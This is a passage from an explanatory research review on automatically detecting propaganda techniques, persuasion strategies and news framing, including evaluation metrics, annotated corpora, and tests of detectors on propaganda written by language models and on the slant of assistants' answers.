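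Hierarchical F1 gives part of the credit when a program finds the right family but the wrong technique. It adds every family above a label to both the gold answer and the program's answer, then compares the two sets:

hierarchical precision = shared labels / labels in the program's set

hierarchical recall = shared labels / labels in the gold set

Suppose the gold label is straw man. With its families, the gold set is {straw man, distraction, reasoning, logos}.

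| Program's answer | Program's set | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Straw man, distraction, reasoning, logos | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Distraction | Distraction, reasoning, logos | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Red herring | Red herring, distraction, reasoning, logos | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Causal oversimplification | Causal oversimplification, simplification, reasoning, logos | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |

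Ordinary F1 would be zero for every answer except the first. The new measure also rewards caution. If the family is certain, naming the exact technique scores 1 when right and 0.75 when wrong, while naming only the family scores 0.86. In this example, guessing the technique raises the average score only if the guess has more than a 43% chance of being right.

Hierarchical F1 gives partial credit, which makes the scores look high. A program that labels every English meme as a smear gets 0.447 on whole memes. A hierarchical F1 of 0.6 is therefore much less impressive than an ordinary F1 of 0.6.

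### How meme detectors fared in unseen languages

Different teams usually had the best score in each language, so comparing one team's scores across languages gives a better idea of how much performance drops. All figures below are hierarchical F1.

| Task and system | English | Bulgarian | Macedonian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 914isthebest | 0.752 | 0.463 | 0.369 | 0.360 |
| Text, OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics | 0.697 | 0.568 | 0.512 | 0.476 |
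| Text, always "smears" | 0.369 | 0.284 | 0.307 | 0.359 |
| Whole meme, HierarchyEverywhere | 0.746 | 0.464 | 0.357 | 0.437 |
| Whole meme, BCAmirs | 0.705 | 0.627 | 0.637 | 0.526 |
| Whole meme, always "smears" | 0.447 | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.486 |

In the text task, 914isthebest won in English with five encoders and extra training examples written by GPT-3.5. In Arabic it did no better than a program that always answers "smears". OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics came third in English but first in the three new languages. It used a large language model with an added classification layer, and used GPT-4 to translate the non-English memes into English. Its loss was between 18% and 32%. A developer who chose a system by its English score would not have picked the best one for any of the new languages.

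HierarchyEverywhere won the English task on whole memes without using the images, training only on the text and additional datasets. Many of the labels that an image adds are "smears", and more than half of the memes have that label, so a program can often guess it without the image.

In the unseen languages, however, HierarchyEverywhere did worse than the constant answer "smears", and BCAmirs came first in all three. BCAmirs had GPT-4 write a description of each meme, and combined it with the meme's text and a numerical representation of the image. The images gave BCAmirs no clear advantage in these languages, even though images need no translation. On whole memes, it beat the constant answer by 0.13 in Bulgarian, 0.08 in Macedonian and 0.04 in Arabic. Its text-only entry beat the constant answer by 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04.

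### Broad families or exact techniques?

Broad labels are easier to get right, because confusing a straw man with a red herring no longer counts as a full mistake. They may also lose less accuracy when a detector is used on new material, but that is less certain.

The evidence is mixed for the broadest label, which records only whether a text contains any technique. In the Slavic debates, programs could usually detect whether a paragraph contained one, even in Croatian. Dimitrov and colleagues set teams the same yes-or-no task on memes, and the best macro F1 was 0.810 in English, but 0.671 in Bulgarian, 0.686 in Macedonian and 0.615 in Arabic. Tossing a coin would score between 0.40 and 0.49 on these test sets, so much of the advantage over guessing in English was lost in the other languages.

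The published rankings don't allow a direct comparison for families in between, such as distraction, because they score either the exact techniques or the hierarchy as a whole. Piskorski and colleagues report that techniques in the distraction and simplification families scored low in 2025, as in earlier years. Broader labels can't help much with these techniques if a program misses the passage altogether. Loaded language and name calling scored comparatively well, and a family label would add little to them.

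Researchers could settle this without new annotation by taking the existing answers from the nine-language competition, replacing each technique with its family, and comparing the drop in scores from seen to unseen languages before and after the replacement.

Developers of a detector for an assistant's replies could also adapt KInIT's simulation by setting aside a genre instead of a language. They might train on news and debates, tune the threshold on tweets, and then repeat this, setting aside each genre in turn. The spread of results would give a rough idea of how much performance might drop on unfamiliar text. They would still need labelled replies to measure the actual drop, since none of these genres consists of answers to one person's question.

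## How are persuasion strategies labelled in conversation?

Researchers studying persuasion in conversation label each sentence or turn with what the speaker is doing, such as telling a personal story or asking about the listener's experience. Most of these labels describe how someone persuades without implying that doing so is wrong. Researchers can also record whether the persuasion worked, because the listener replies, unlike the readers of a news article.

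### PersuasionForGood

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One worker in each pair had to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategies, while their partners knew only that they would discuss a charity. Afterwards both privately entered a donation, and 54% of the partners gave something.

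The resulting corpus, PersuasionForGood, has 1,017 dialogues, of which the researchers labelled 300. They labelled each sentence separately because a single turn often contains several different moves. Of their ten strategies, seven are appeals and three are inquiries, which help the persuader build a relationship with the partner or adapt later appeals to them.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
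|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons or evidence that a donation will help | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to arouse feelings such as empathy, anger or guilt | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials or achievements | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then for more | 134 |
| Self-modelling | Offers to donate as an example to follow | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 91 |
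| Donation information | Explains how donating works | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the partner knows the charity | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the partner's opinions or expectations | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the partner's own experience of charity | 151 |

The remaining 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences have no strategy label. They include greetings, thanks and the request to donate, which the researchers didn't count as a strategy because every persuader has to make it.

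In the following invented exchange, Nadia asks Leo to give to a children's clinic.

| What Leo has just said | Nadia's sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Have you heard of the Harbour Clinic? | Source-related inquiry |
| He has not heard of it | It treated 9,000 children last year, and its accounts are on its website. | Credibility appeal |
| He asks whether a small gift would help | Fifty cents pays for one dose of vaccine. | Logical appeal |
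| (same turn) | I'm giving fifty cents of my own pay. | Self-modelling |
| He asks how he would pay | The researchers will take it out of your payment. | Donation information |

The sentence about the vaccine could be foot-in-the-door if Nadia later asks for a dollar, but an annotator who has read only up to that sentence can't tell.

Four research assistants reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for every category, compared with 0.34 in the 2023 news campaign. Their task was easier because they had ten strategies instead of 23, every dialogue was about the same charity, and they labelled whole sentences, so they could not disagree about where a span began. They had also helped to write the scheme. But their agreement was measured on only five conversations, and each assistant then labelled a separate share of the remaining conversations alone.

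### The classifier and its baseline

Wang and colleagues' classifier is a neural network that processes the words of a sentence in order and keeps the strongest signals. Its other inputs are the partner's previous utterance, the turn's position in the dialogue, a sentiment score and some character-level features. It labels the sentence with one of the ten strategies or "no strategy".

The classifier's accuracy was 74.8% and its macro F1 was 59.6, so it did much worse on some labels than on others. It sometimes wrongly labelled personal stories as emotion appeals, because stories often contain emotional words.

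The paper compares this accuracy with a majority baseline of 18.1%, the score a program would get by always answering "credibility appeal". But the most common label is "no strategy", and a program that always chose it would be right 40% of the time. The classifier still beats this higher baseline, but by much less than the paper suggests.

### Which strategies went with donations?

Only donation information had a statistically significant association with giving. Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions make donating easier, but also that people who already want to donate may ask how. Leo's last question in the invented exchange would produce this pattern. The association could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested ten strategies without correcting for the number of tests. Even if no strategy had an effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of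 producing at least one significant result.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) repeated the analysis on all 1,017 dialogues, using language models to label turns with 41 strategies and correcting for multiple tests. Partners donated in 32.7% of the dialogues with a guilt appeal and 56.0% of those without one. The 2019 scheme included guilt under emotion appeal, which showed no association with donating, so a broad label can evidently hide an association between a narrower strategy and donating.

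These results don't show that guilt puts people off, because persuaders may have turned to guilt after sensing a refusal. That would explain why 45.9% of partners donated when the first guilt appeal came early in the dialogue, but only 15.6% did when it came late. Randomly assigning roles does not remove this problem, because persuaders can change their approach as soon as their partners reply. Researchers would have to assign the strategies at random too, which is easier with a chatbot. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* took a step towards this in 2020 with a persuading chatbot built around the same ten strategies.

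Strategies also predict very little about whether someone donates. The broad categories of strategy scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall donation rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding the partner's sentiment and interest during the conversation raised the score to 0.082.

Even so, a recorded outcome is an advantage over the news corpora, which don't record whether an article changed anyone's mind. It also shows that 88 of the 236 partners who agreed to donate in the labelled dialogues gave nothing. The amounts are less trustworthy than the yes-or-no outcome, since the two papers report average donations of $0.35 and $2.17 for the same corpus.

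### Negotiation and resistance

Negotiators want something for themselves, so researchers need different labels for their strategies. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,030 dialogues in which two people posing as campsite neighbours divided up packages of food, water and firewood. Three experts labelled 396 of them with nine strategies. Some strategies are prosocial, such as making small talk or saying one doesn't need an item, and others are "proself", such as playing down the other person's needs.

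Agreement between annotators varied widely, from an alpha of 0.89 for arguments based on someone else's needs to 0.42 for empathy and for coordination. The researchers left those two out of their classifier. For the other seven strategies, separately fine-tuned versions of BERT averaged an F1 of 58.5. A single network that learned all seven together, with extra training on unlabelled dialogues and repeated examples, reached 68.3. Most of the gain came from the two rarest strategies, whose F1 scores rose from 16 to 46 and from 20 to 47.

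The partner's resistance can be labelled too. *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) labels seven resisting strategies, including attacking the source, making counterarguments, asking for information and stalling, in 530 charity dialogues and 800 bargaining dialogues. If Leo replied that his money probably wouldn't reach the children, he would be attacking the source. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of about 0.79, but only after several rounds of discussing disagreements and revising their flowchart.

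A classifier that used the earlier conversation had a macro F1 of 0.558 on the charity dialogues, versus 0.522 for a similar one that was given each utterance alone. On the bargaining dialogues, the gain was only about 0.01. Wang and colleagues had found a gain of 0.003 when they added the partner's last utterance to their sentence model, and some ways of encoding that utterance made the results worse. Context may matter more for resistance because a reply such as "not today" means little without the request before it.

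The partner's strategies predicted the donation outcome slightly better than the persuader's, with a macro F1 of 0.618 against 0.588. This comparison is partly circular, because one resisting strategy, self-assertion, includes outright refusal to donate, and recognising a refusal does little to explain why persuasion fails.

### Can success stand in for labels?

Online requests for loans or gifts are one-sided, but their outcomes are public. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Let's Make Your Request More Persuasive*, used them to reduce the amount of labelling by hand. They studied messages on the lending website Kiva in which members urged others to support a borrower. Their method is semi-supervised, meaning that it combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one:

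1. The network predicts a strategy for each sentence.
2. It uses those predictions to estimate how many people the message persuaded to lend.
3. It learns from its errors on 1,060 messages with human labels, and from the number of lenders alone on about 40,000 others.

The extra messages raised accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1%, but a simpler network trained only on the labelled sentences reached 52.1%, so the practical gain was about four percentage points. The researchers also discarded every sentence on which the two annotators disagreed, which makes the test easier than real use.

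*Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies* (Chen and Yang, 2021) tests a related method on text from Kiva and two Reddit forums, one for borrowing money and one for requesting free pizza. With 20 labelled posts from the pizza forum, its best system had a macro F1 of 41.0, compared with 30.6 for ordinary BERT.

Very little of this improvement seems to come from the outcomes. The researchers also compared two smaller models that learned from unlabelled sentences, only one of which also used outcomes. With 20 labelled posts per site, using the outcomes added 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. One likely reason is that the text barely predicts success. Only 30.1% of pizza requests succeeded, so always predicting failure would be right about 70% of the time if the test posts were typical, compared with 67.8% for the best system.

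The effect of a strategy also depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues found that stressing urgency was associated with less lending on Kiva but more success on the pizza forum. A finding from one charity may therefore not hold for another, let alone for an assistant that gives advice.

Debates offer a different kind of outcome, a changed view. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) found that the amount of back-and-forth helped to predict which challengers succeeded, as did how the reply's wording related to that of the original post. They could study success without labelling strategies. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) adds strategy scores from language models, and cautions that mistakes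 in recognising strategies make the predictions noisier.

### Language models as labellers

Language models have made it cheap to label whole corpora, but the models often disagree with people and with one another. Petrova and colleagues gave three open models the strategy definitions, the turn to label and up to five earlier turns. All three chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of the 10,600 turns. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.54.

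To compare one model's labels with the human labels from 2019, the researchers had to reduce both schemes to three classes: appeals, inquiries and everything else. Even then, agreement was only 0.507 (kappa). An expert who checked 100 of the model's labels accepted 84, but people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

All three models agreed on only 16 guilt dialogues, yet the dialogues each model labelled as guilt had a donation rate about 23 percentage points lower than the others. Noisy labels can apparently support a conclusion about a whole corpus even when they are too unreliable to judge a single conversation.

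*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) tests linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its answers. The probes distinguish logical, emotional and credibility appeals, and can follow a conversation turn by turn with little computation. On strategy labels for PersuasionForGood, GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of only 0.33. Because this agreement was so low, the paper scores the probes by how closely they match GPT-4. A good score therefore shows that a probe's labels match GPT-4's, which often differ from a person's.

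Models over-flag persuasion in conversation, as they do in news. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a model labelled ten strategies in conversations between people and chatbots. On the human turns, it made 31 correct flags and 30 false ones and missed four cases, giving a precision of 51% and a recall of 89%. On the chatbot's turns, precision was 65% and recall 97%. The recall figures are probably too high, because the reviewer was correcting the model's labels and may have overlooked some of the cases the model missed.

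Smaller models can also score lower than older classifiers. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tested how well open models with seven or eight billion parameters label six persuasion strategies in social deduction games, in which players hide their roles and accuse one another. The models' average F1 ranged from 36 to 57, while an older classifier trained for the task scored 61.

Agreement figures are hard to interpret when nearly every conversation has the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a human coder marked the label "questions" as present in all 19 test cases, and a model agreed on 17. Raw agreement was 89.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement when one coder marks every case as present. The model may have applied the label well, but we can't tell without cases that the human coder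 marked as absent.

### Describing a move and judging it

The news lists mostly name devices that a critical reader might object to, such as appeal to authority. The PersuasionForGood label closest to this, credibility appeal, also covers linking to the charity's website, which lets the partner check the claim. PersuasionForGood also has labels for donation information and questions about the partner, which have no counterpart in the news lists.

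The conversation labels don't record whether a move is honest. Nadia's sentence about 9,000 children is labelled a credibility appeal whether the figure is true or invented. In the campsite negotiations, researchers assigned participants' priorities at random and asked them to think of reasons for those priorities. "We have kids with us" gets the same label whether or not the speaker has children. The "proself" label marks an argument as serving the speaker's own interests, which people normally pursue in a negotiation.

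Petrova and colleagues call guilt induction psychologically manipulative, but they group it with ordinary moral appeals under norms, morality and values. Their label therefore describes the kind of pressure without indicating whether it was unfair to apply it.

Some schemes include unethical strategies. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), GPT-4o labelled sentences from three persuasion scenarios using a list of strategies that includes deception, and the researchers grouped the strategies by their ethical character. One author checked 210 labels and found 88% correct. But GPT-4o had applied the deception label to only 35 of roughly 10,600 sentences, so a random sample of 210 would be expected to contain about one, and the 88% would almost entirely measure how well GPT-4o applies the other labels.

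## Can software detect how an issue is framed?

Software can list the general frames in a news article, such as economics or security, with the best F1 scores ranging from 0.45 to 0.71 depending on the language. These labels mostly show which aspects of an issue the article discusses, and are little help in determining which way it leans. To find out whether an assistant's answers lean, researchers have to compare many answers to the same question.

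### Emphasis and equivalent wording

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. During the Cold War, for example, American news often presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

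Psychologists also use "framing" to mean wording the same facts in different but equivalent ways. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, and others read that 10 of 100 die. The long-term results for both treatments were also given as survival to the first group and as deaths to the second. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, and 44% of the people who read about deaths chose it, compared with 18% of those who read about survival. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

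A program could in principle convert "10 die" into "90 live" and check that the facts match. It can't do that with Entman's kind of framing, where articles emphasise different aspects of an issue and so contain different information. Most computational research concerns emphasis. *Media Framing* (Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann, 2024) surveyed 152 papers and found 106 on emphasis and only four on equivalent wording.

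Emphasis matters for detecting manipulation because a text can steer readers without using any of the listed techniques. Here are two invented openings for the Port Ellery item.

> Closing the naval yard at Port Ellery will save 40 million a year, the government said after Tuesday's vote.

> The naval yard at Port Ellery, which employs 1,100 people, will close after Tuesday's vote.

Both could be accurate, and an annotator would find nothing to mark in either. But one presents the closure as a question of public money and the other as a question of jobs. Each also omits what the other includes, so framing overlaps with card stacking, which the 2019 list excludes.

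Framing can affect readers. *A Survey of Computational Framing Analysis Approaches* (Ali and Hassan, 2022) recounts an experiment with two news stories about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. People who read a story that framed the rally as a free speech issue were more tolerant of it than people who read one that framed it as a public order issue. But Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone, because readers also bring their own beliefs.

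### The Media Frames Corpus

Social scientists traditionally draw up a separate list of frames for each issue, which makes it hard to compare issues. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, used one general list for immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. It has 14 frames and an "other" category:

- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
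- legality and constitutionality
- policy prescription and evaluation
- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public opinion
- political
- external regulation and reputation

Nineteen undergraduates labelled thousands of articles from 13 US newspapers. For each article, they noted every frame, highlighted the words that suggested it, and chose one primary frame.

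The annotators agreed much more about the primary frame than about which words to highlight. For the highlights, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 on same-sex marriage, 0.23 on smoking, and 0.16 on immigration. The immigration figure rose to 0.20 when a later group labelled articles with better guidelines. This version of alpha squares the length of any mismatch. Two annotators both marked "cultural make-up" as cultural identity in a Denver Post editorial, but one of them included 50 more characters, which counted as 2,500 units of disagreement. Card and colleagues consider the measure too harsh because the guidelines gave little instruction on where a highlight should begin and end.

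As well as disagreeing about boundaries, annotators found different numbers of frames. One averaged 2.0 per article and another averaged 3.7. The two annotators also labelled the opening paragraph of the same editorial differently, one as policy and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues regard such differences as useful evidence of how different audiences interpret a text.

### Fourteen frames in nine languages

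For SemEval-2023, Piskorski and colleagues dropped the "other" category and asked teams to list which of the remaining 14 frames each article used. The official score was micro F1. The table's third column gives the score a program would get by listing all 14 frames for every article, calculated from the published average number of frames per article. Polish articles average 5.9 frames, so the program's precision is 5.9/14, or 42%. Its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.59.

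| Language | Frames per test article | F1 for listing all 14 | Best micro F1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.711 | MarsEclipse |
| Polish | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.673 | MarsEclipse |
| Italian | 3.8 | 0.43 | 0.617 | MarsEclipse |
| English | 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.579 | SheffieldVeraAI |
| French | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.553 | MarsEclipse |
| Russian | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.450 | MarsEclipse |
| Georgian (unseen) | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.654 | SheffieldVeraAI |
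| Spanish (unseen) | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.571 | mCPT |
| Greek (unseen) | 2.9 | 0.34 | 0.546 | SheffieldVeraAI |

German and Polish have the highest scores partly because their articles contain the most frames. In Polish and English, the best system beat the program that lists every frame by only about 0.08. Russian has the lowest score, but its best system beat that program by 0.29.

The MarsEclipse team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa with a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to articles that share frames and different ones to articles that don't. The mCPT team used a similar loss, training on all the languages together and then on each one separately. SheffieldVeraAI combined several encoders, after training some of them further to predict hidden words in the competition's articles.

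Frame detection carried over to new languages better than technique detection did. SheffieldVeraAI averaged 0.571 on frames in the six training languages and 0.570 in the three unseen ones, while its score for techniques fell by 42%. One likely reason is that words about costs or courts indicate the same frame in any language. A program can also search a whole article for such words, whereas the technique task required an answer for each paragraph.

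### Frames or topics?

This explanation also suggests that the programs may be detecting topics rather than how issues are framed. When KInIT announced the results, it described framing detection as finding "what topic the article addressed". Ali and Hassan's main criticism of the general list is that its categories are too broad to show how a text presents an issue. They argue that both stories about the Klan rally would probably count as crime and justice.

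The rally is a poor example because an annotator could tell the two stories apart. The definitions in the Media Frames Corpus put rights and freedoms in the legality category and public safety in the health and safety category. The Denver Post editorial supports the criticism better. One passage says that immigration helps the economy by adding workers and taxpayers and harms it by adding users of public services, and both annotators labelled all of it economic. An article that made only one of these arguments would get the same label.

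*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* has a similar problem. This 2025 study applied the general frames to text from four language models and found that morality was the dominant frame on blasphemy laws, and that fairness and equality was prominent on LGBTQ rights. One would expect those frames from the subjects alone.

Otmakhova and colleagues agree that most researchers treat frames as topics, and add that framing requires a competing interpretation. For example, a sentence saying that a politician killed thousands of people with a pandemic policy frames the politician, because readers could assign the responsibility differently. A sentence saying that a convicted serial killer killed over 190 people states a fact, however emotional the wording. A program that only recognises killing as a theme would treat the two sentences alike.

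Researchers have tried three kinds of more specific label. One is a list of frames for a single issue. Ali and Hassan describe a corpus of 1,300 headlines about gun violence, labelled with nine such frames, on which a BERT classifier reached about 84% accuracy. Even with these specific frames, a headline counted as political if it merely mentioned a politician's name. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about mpox, uses issue-specific frames because general ones missed too much, although this made comparison with other issues harder.

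Another approach labels the people and organisations in a story. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) gives a program an article and the position of each name, and has it assign roles from a list of 22, grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent. In Marsh's account of Port Ellery, the government would be an antagonist and the workers innocent. These labels show which side an account takes, since a minister might reverse the roles while discussing the same jobs.

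Narrative labels also record which character a text focuses on. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) calls a frame heroic, blaming or victimising depending on whether that character is the hero, the villain or the victim. Two articles could both cast climate activists as heroes and the government as the villain, but one might praise the activists while the other attacks the government.

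Detecting roles and narratives works better for news stories than for an assistant's answer to a policy question, which may list arguments without blaming anyone. For such answers, researchers can instead measure how much emphasis each argument gets.

### Emphasis in assistants' answers

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight language models neutral questions on 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They asked each question five times at each of five word limits, from 50 to 1,000 words, and five times with no limit. Excluding refusals, they collected 6,645 answers.

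They compared the answers with an existing list of 243 arguments, up to seven for each side of a topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether an answer asserted each argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. It agreed with two human annotators at a kappa of about 0.9, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.85. Agreement was far higher than for general frames or persuasion techniques, probably because the judge was looking for specific arguments and did not have to mark where they began and ended.

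Three of the measurements were:

- Priority: how consistently a model asserts an argument in answers of 50 to 200 words, where it has to leave most arguments out.
- Elaboration: the share of an answer's words that an argument receives.
- Position: which side the first argument supports.

The researchers then labeled the two sides of most topics as libertarian and authoritarian on social questions, or as left and right on economic ones. A positive "tilt" means more emphasis on libertarian or left arguments. A model that treated every argument alike would have a tilt of 0.04 on social questions and 0.06 on economic ones, because the list isn't perfectly balanced.

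| Measure, average of eight models | Social questions | Economic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt in priority | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Tilt in elaboration | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Answers opening with a libertarian or left argument | 62.5% | 57.3% |

Every model exceeded the equal-treatment figures for priority and elaboration. On coverage, the share of arguments that an answer asserts, Grok 4 was slightly below the equal-treatment figure for economic questions. The paper still counts it as leaning left on those questions because its tilt was above zero.

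The economic results are less certain because only nine topics had an economic side. A tilt doesn't prove unfairness on any topic, since the comparison treats all the listed arguments as deserving equal space. Some arguments may be stronger than others, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not measure whether they were sound.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The way a single answer frames an issue is weak evidence that a model leans one way, because every answer has to put some point first and leave others out. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. A single answer can also suggest the opposite of a model's overall lean. Abolishing capital punishment is usually a libertarian position, and Grok 4's answers to social questions lean libertarian overall, but one of its answers dismissed two arguments for abolition.

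The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested politically loaded terms and built-in assumptions. In its main analysis of seven models, assumptions in the question shifted the political stance of every model's answers, both in open text and in multiple choice. Researchers therefore need to vary the wording and give each model the same set of questions. *IssueBench* (2025) does this with 2,490,576 prompts, which combine 212 issues, three ways of framing each issue and 3,916 templates that ask for a piece of writing. It measures the stance of the resulting texts, but the same design would also work for measuring emphasis.

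Suppose an auditor asks two assistants about Port Ellery in three wordings, 40 times each, and counts how many answers open with the savings instead of an argument against closure. These counts are invented.

| Question | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Should the naval yard close? | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Should the government save money by closing the yard? | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Should the government abandon the yard? | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
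| All three | 84 of 120 (70%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

Assistant A opens with the savings more often under every wording. The overall gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/120 + 0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.20 ± 0.12

The difference on these three questions is therefore unlikely to be chance, although other wordings or topics could give a different result. Wording has a larger effect than the choice of assistant. Across both assistants, 83% of answers to the "save money" question open with the savings, compared with 38% for the "abandon" question. An auditor who asked A only about abandoning the yard and B only about saving money would find that 50% of A's answers and 75% of B's open with the savings, and would conclude that B, not A, favoured closure.

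The counts don't show which assistant is fairer. B's even split would distort the issue if the savings were trivial and the job losses severe. To judge fairness, the auditor needs a standard from outside the answers, such as an independent assessment of the arguments.

The same method can compare the answers A gives to different users. Suppose A opens with the savings in 30 of 40 answers when the user mentions paying taxes, but in only 12 of 40 when the user mentions working at the yard. That may be ordinary helpfulness, since a worker has good reason to ask about jobs first. It would be more worrying if the answers to workers left out the savings entirely. The auditor can check this by counting how often each argument appears anywhere in the answer.

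## Do the detectors work on propaganda written by language models?

Detectors trained on human-written news recognise openly propagandistic articles written by language models about as well as trained annotators do. They are less reliable at identifying the individual techniques in those articles. The main test used only overt, one-sided propaganda.

Propagandists already use language models. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories in September 2023. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and in a survey experiment the new articles were no less persuasive than the old ones. *When Agents Persuade* cites another experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), in which 43.5% of people who read propaganda written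 by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

### Two detectors trained on human news

*When Agents Persuade* has the most detailed test of detectors on propaganda written by language models. Its document detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, has an F1 of 0.98, although the mix of articles in the test made it easy. Six more RoBERTa models were each trained to detect whether a sentence contains a particular propaganda technique. These averaged an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.30 for marking the exact phrases.

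Much of that gain comes from the easier task, since a sentence detector can't get the boundaries wrong. The scores may also be too high. For name calling, the reported F1 is 0.84, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.85, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. The published figures are therefore probably averages over the "yes" and "no" answers, which also count sentences correctly left unmarked.

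The document detector was trained partly on QProp articles that three annotators had relabelled, because QProp's original labels are based on each outlet's reputation. One annotator read all 500 articles and the other two read 250 each. Their agreement with the first annotator (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62 and 0.60, and rose to 0.87 and 0.84 after they discussed their differences and labelled the articles again.

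The paper's main text describes these 500 articles as a random sample, but according to its appendix, half came from outlets flagged as propagandistic. The 135 articles that the annotators agreed were propaganda should therefore be compared with the 250 from flagged outlets, not with the 56 expected in a purely random sample. The annotators judged that at least 96 of those 250 articles (38%) were not propaganda.

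The researchers then used the finished detector to relabel QProp's test articles. They chose 1,000 of these articles, had a language model reduce each to a one-sentence thesis, and prompted three models to write two kinds of article from these theses. The first prompt was for propaganda with an extreme viewpoint, only facts that supported it, and a "passionate and urgent tone". The second was for a neutral article without emotionally charged language.

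| Model | Flagged when asked for propaganda | Flagged when asked for neutral news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

These figures depend on both the detector's accuracy and how well each model followed its instructions. Because the two prompts specify opposite styles, their outputs are also easier to classify than an ordinary opinion column, which may be both passionate and fair.

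### How well the detectors agreed with people

Three experts checked 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's labels, to separate the detector's errors from the models' behaviour. One read all 200, and the others read 100 each. The experts agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), and the detector's labels matched each expert's at least as closely (kappas of 0.86, 0.97 and 0.91).

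The detector did not flag 115 of these articles. The first expert found no propaganda among them, and the other two found one case each. This suggests that when the detector didn't flag an article, Llama had usually failed to write propaganda despite being prompted to. The experts disagreed more about the 85 flagged articles. The first rejected 13 of the flags, while the other two, who had divided the same articles between them, rejected a total of three.

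The three experts had also relabelled the QProp articles, and two of them co-wrote the paper. The detector was trained partly on their labels, so other annotators might agree with it less. The check also didn't cover GPT-4o or Mistral.

The researchers compared how many instances of each technique the detector and the experts found in an article. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which squares the difference between the two counts, so a difference of two is penalized four times as heavily as a difference of one.

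| Technique | F1 on human news | Agreement between experts | Agreement between detector and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Name calling | 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
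| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

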